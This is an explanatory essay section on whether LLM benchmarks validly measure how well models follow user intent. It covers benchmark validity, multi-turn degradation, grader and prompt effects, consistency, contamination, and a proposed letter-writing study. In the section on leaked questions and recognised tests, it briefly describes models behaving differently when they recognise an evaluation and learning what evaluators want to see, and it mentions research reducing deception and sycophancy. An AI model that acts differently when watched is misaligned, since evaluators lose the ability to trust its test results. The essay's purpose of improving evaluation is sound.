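A test can give accurate, repeatable scores and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, which here is how well a model follows user intent. Premise 4, that the tests in use would reveal any failure of the other three premises, depends on construct validity.

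### Tests that share a name

A test has content validity if its questions cover the whole property it is meant to measure. For user intent, that would include vague requests, requests based on false beliefs, and requests that leave out the user's most important requirement. IFEval includes none of these, because every requirement it scores is stated in the prompt.

Convergent validity means that different tests of the same property rank models in much the same order. Feuer and colleagues' results from the previous section do not show this, because tests with known answers ranked the Tülu and Magpie models in the opposite order from an AI judge.

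*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for checking both kinds of validity. A user describes a skill, a language model writes sample test questions for it, and the tool finds similar questions among about 70,000 from existing benchmarks. An AI judge then marks which results are relevant.

When the researchers searched for questions about writing a function in Python, the judge rated 87% of the results relevant. The figure was 74% for C++, 29% for Java and 10% for Go, so a high "coding" score is little evidence about a model's ability in Go. A poor search could lower these percentages, but a simple keyword search showed the same pattern.

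To check convergent validity, Diddee and colleagues ran eight models on established benchmarks and on other questions that people had judged relevant to the same skills. Some model rankings reversed between the two sets of questions, while others held. The best models on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could rank near the bottom on text-completion questions about the same subject. For "solving puzzles", one benchmark has models count coloured objects in a row, while another includes a request for help from someone who has never done a crossword. A model could easily do well on only one of these tasks.

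Scores should also predict which models people prefer. Gutierrez and colleagues, who found that ordinary benchmark averages barely do this for large models, got better predictions by weighting the questions:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … 

Here *x*ₘ is the model's result on question *m*, and *w*ₘ is a weight learned from other models whose preference ranking is known. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, weighting raised the correlations with preference rankings from at most 0.20 to between 0.33 and 0.71. The benchmarks therefore contain useful information that is lost in a plain average. But learning the weights required results from about 1,000 models, and the preferences were simulated.

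### What alignment benchmarks leave out

Common benchmarks do not test some parts of following intent at all. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) audits 16 of them and distinguishes four levels of evidence, which this section illustrates with a letter-writing assistant.

| Level | What the evidence concerns | Example |
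|---|---|---|
| Model | Properties that training produces | Training has made polite wording more likely |
| Response | Outputs for fixed inputs | A judge scores letters written from 500 fixed prompts |
| Interaction | How the model takes part in a conversation | The model asks about tone when the request leaves it open |
| Deployment | The whole system in use | Tenants who use the product get letters they are willing to send |

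A system's behaviour can be written as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model, *S* is everything built around it, such as prompts, memory and tools, and *C* is the context, including users and oversight. Suppose two hospital systems use the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction directly, while the other first asks about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. Testing the model alone cannot reveal this difference.

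Two trained coders, who were not among the researchers, scored each benchmark from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured) on eight properties: handling incomplete requests, letting users steer the process, helping them verify the output, remembering earlier turns, maintaining shared understanding, repairing misunderstandings, adapting to the individual, and realistic workflows.

To measure the coders' agreement, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

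κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of scores on which the coders agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. For the first 11 benchmarks, they agreed on 92% of scores and κ was 0.85, which implies chance agreement of about 47%. For all 16 benchmarks, κ was 0.87. It was only 0.577 for handling incomplete requests, the property closest to unstated intent. The researchers settled borderline cases cautiously, giving no credit unless a benchmark explicitly tested this. They call this approach conservative, but it also makes the gaps they report look larger.

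None of the 16 benchmarks got any credit for testing whether a model helps users verify its output. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools under a company's policies, got credit for steering, and it scored just 1. Four benchmarks were about interaction, but each covered a different set of properties. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations but scored 0 on incomplete requests, because it grades one response against a checklist.

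Some tests outside the audit cover verification. For example, a summarising task described below grades citations, which help readers check claims. The gap is therefore in the benchmarks developers usually cite, not in every test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested three models with four setups. A prompt designed to support verification raised Claude Opus 4.7's verification-support score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33. They take this as evidence that testing models alone isn't enough. But it also shows that the choice of model matters, since the same prompt raised the score of only one of the two.

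There is a good case for model-level and response-level tests, because one model may go into thousands of products and its developer can't test them all. Fixed prompts also let evaluators compare companies' models and trace a change in score to a change in the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that such tests are useful proxies with limited validity. They suggest giving every model the same setup in conversation tests so that the results can be compared.

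### When the request arrives in pieces

A tenant might type "Write to my landlord about the heating" without mentioning that they want to renew the lease in March. A good assistant might ask about the tenant's relationship with the landlord, or write a letter polite enough not to harm it. A benchmark that states every requirement gives no credit for either approach, and one that grades a single reply may count a clarifying question as a failure to answer.

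*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals one fact at a time. A model given the rate and the target, but not the fact about melting, might answer three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

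GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece of the instructions to reveal next. The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks: programming, database queries, tool use, mathematics, describing tables, and summarising documents with citations. Scores were on average 39% lower than with complete instructions. When all the pieces came in a single message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording wasn't the main cause of the drop.

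"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" repeated each conversation ten times to separate ability from reliability. When instructions were spread over several messages instead of given all at once, a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between that score and its 10th-percentile score more than doubled. Models often answered too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong answers. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. Repeating all earlier information in every user message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it got with complete instructions.

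The simulation is harsher than real life in that the simulated user reveals at most one piece of information per turn, so a model that sensibly asks three questions gets only one answer. However, the two models Laban and colleagues tested with fewer pieces became unreliable even with only two. The simulation is also too easy in one respect, because the user always supplies all the necessary information in the end.

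Newer models do somewhat better. The loss shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues, in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured the loss on a scale from 0 to 1 and found 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest loss. Similarly, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) describes a model whose 5.1-point lead in question answering disappeared over several turns. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

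Li and colleagues also replaced each model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. On tasks with right and wrong answers, 51% of the failed conversations then succeeded, and 15% of the successful ones failed. The change helped most with tool use but made programming results worse, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code. Some of the differences may just be variation between attempts.

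Training can reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) used a model's own single-turn behaviour to teach it how to answer at the end of a conversation, and example replies to teach it to wait until then. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. The weakness therefore seems to come at least partly from the usual training examples, which developers can change.

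### How the grader changes the result

Whether instruction tuning appears to help can depend on the grader. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* compared tuned models with their base models on competition mathematics, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. The table shows the tuned model's lead in percentage points under two automatic graders. A minus sign means the base model did better.

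| Model | Standard grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi K2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

The graders marked the same answers but used different rules for reading mathematical notation. Scores also depended on the prompt. On school mathematics, the tuned Llama 3 70B scored almost 33 points below its base model when the prompt included no worked examples, but only about four points below when it included eight.

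This isn't good evidence that tuning damages reasoning. The researchers made each base model start its attempts with different tokens, while the tuned models' attempts varied only by chance. This difference may have favoured the base models. Also, because each model gets 20 attempts, the score doesn't change if tuning makes a model right 15 times instead of once. That improvement matters to users, who usually see one answer.

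### Getting it right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. At least three of four people solved each original.

Each model answered every question six times. If it was right *c* times, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

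C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but its chance of four right answers is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance of getting all 16 answers right.

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
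| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The first four models score similarly on a single try, but a company that needs the same task done correctly every day would notice the difference. Inconsistency doesn't explain all of the shortfall, since on average about half of it came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

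The standard is also very strict. People answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time. At that rate, a person whose errors were independent would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the scores don't show how often models fail at ordinary requests.

Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which has little to do with intent. But in about 8% of them, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. An assistant that does this may give users what people usually ask for and miss what is different about their request.

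### Leaked questions and recognised tests

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. If a model would get 70% of new questions right but has memorised the answers to the 20% of a test that leaked, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%.

Changing the questions can reveal memorisation. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Kimi K2's score fell from 94.2% to 76.3% when the problems were changed enough that memorised solutions no longer worked, and Llama 3 70B's fell from 59.8% to 22.2%. These drops suggest memorisation but don't prove it, because the new problems may be harder. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private, which protects against leaks but not against training on similar questions.

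A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case the score measures only its behaviour in tests, even if the test has many questions. This probably matters little for following word limits, but it matters much more for honesty or harmful behaviour, where a model may have learned what evaluators want to see.

Developers can at least avoid training methods that make a model more aware of being evaluated. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy. When the agents worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers rejected any method that increased this awareness. Developers can also compare a model's behaviour in obviously artificial tests and realistic ones. A difference would be a warning,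 but finding none would be only weak reassurance, since the model might recognise both as tests.

### Checking a benchmark before relying on it

Chen and colleagues checked each benchmark by hand before letting the agents use it. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses, and accepted the benchmark only if it met four conditions:

- The reference answers were correct.
- It differed from the other benchmarks for the same problem in its subject, source of data, scoring or format.
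- The responses showed the behaviour in question and not confusion about the task.
- It ran in about 30 minutes, if necessary in a shortened version.

The third condition is a direct check of construct validity. A model that gives a false answer because it misread the question hasn't deceived anyone. But 25 examples is a small sample, and if 5% of the reference answers were wrong, it would have a 28% chance of containing no errors.

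For each problem, the researchers also hid one benchmark from the agents, which tested the same underlying behaviour in new scenarios or a new format. In a separate experiment, optimising for a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalised.

A method could pass Chen and colleagues' check on general abilities even if it lowered scores substantially. They rejected a method only if the tuned model's 95% confidence interval on IFEval or either of two other tests was entirely below the original model's. IFEval scores fell for all ten of the main methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, yet all ten passed. With 200 prompts, the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If the methods had no real effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall about one time in a thousand. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse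 but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

### A test of intent in letter writing

A developer that wants to show its model follows users' intent when it drafts letters should specify the product and its users, for example people writing complaints in English through a particular app. Success would then be evidence about complaints, but not about contracts or condolence letters.

The requests should come from people who need a letter. After the model's training is complete, the developer could invite a random sample of 400 people who have just opened the app and let them type whatever they normally would. Waiting until then ensures that their requests can't be in the training data. People who give up halfway should count as failures, because leaving them out would remove the users the model served worst.

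Each person should state their own intent to an interviewer after sending the request but before seeing a reply. They say what the letter is for, what it must include or avoid, and what they are happy to leave to the model. The tenant might say that the letter has to get the heating repaired without endangering the lease renewal. The model never sees this statement. The conversation then continues, and the tenant can answer questions or ask for changes. Stating the intent first makes it harder for people to decide afterwards that they wanted whatever the model wrote.

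The same people then compare the final letter with their statement and decide whether they would send it without important changes. They are the best judges of purpose and tone, but they might miss a false legal claim, so a specialist who doesn't know which model wrote the letter should check the facts. A letter succeeds only if it passes both checks. The specialist should report unfair threats against the landlord separately, since the claim being tested is only about user intent. To measure consistency, the developer can run each opening request several times and have trained raters compare the drafts with the statements.

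The developer should decide in advance what would refute the claim. Suppose the claim is that at least 90% of letters succeed. With 400 people, 346 or fewer successes would put the whole 95% confidence interval below 90% and refute it. At least 371 successes would support it, and anything in between would be inconclusive.

A high total shouldn't be enough, though, because some people's statements will contain an essential requirement that their request left out, like the tenant's lease renewal. The developer could set a separate minimum for this group, such as 75%, and treat a result clearly below it as refuting the claim. A model that succeeds with everyone else but fails this group is good at following complete instructions, which is easier than following intent.
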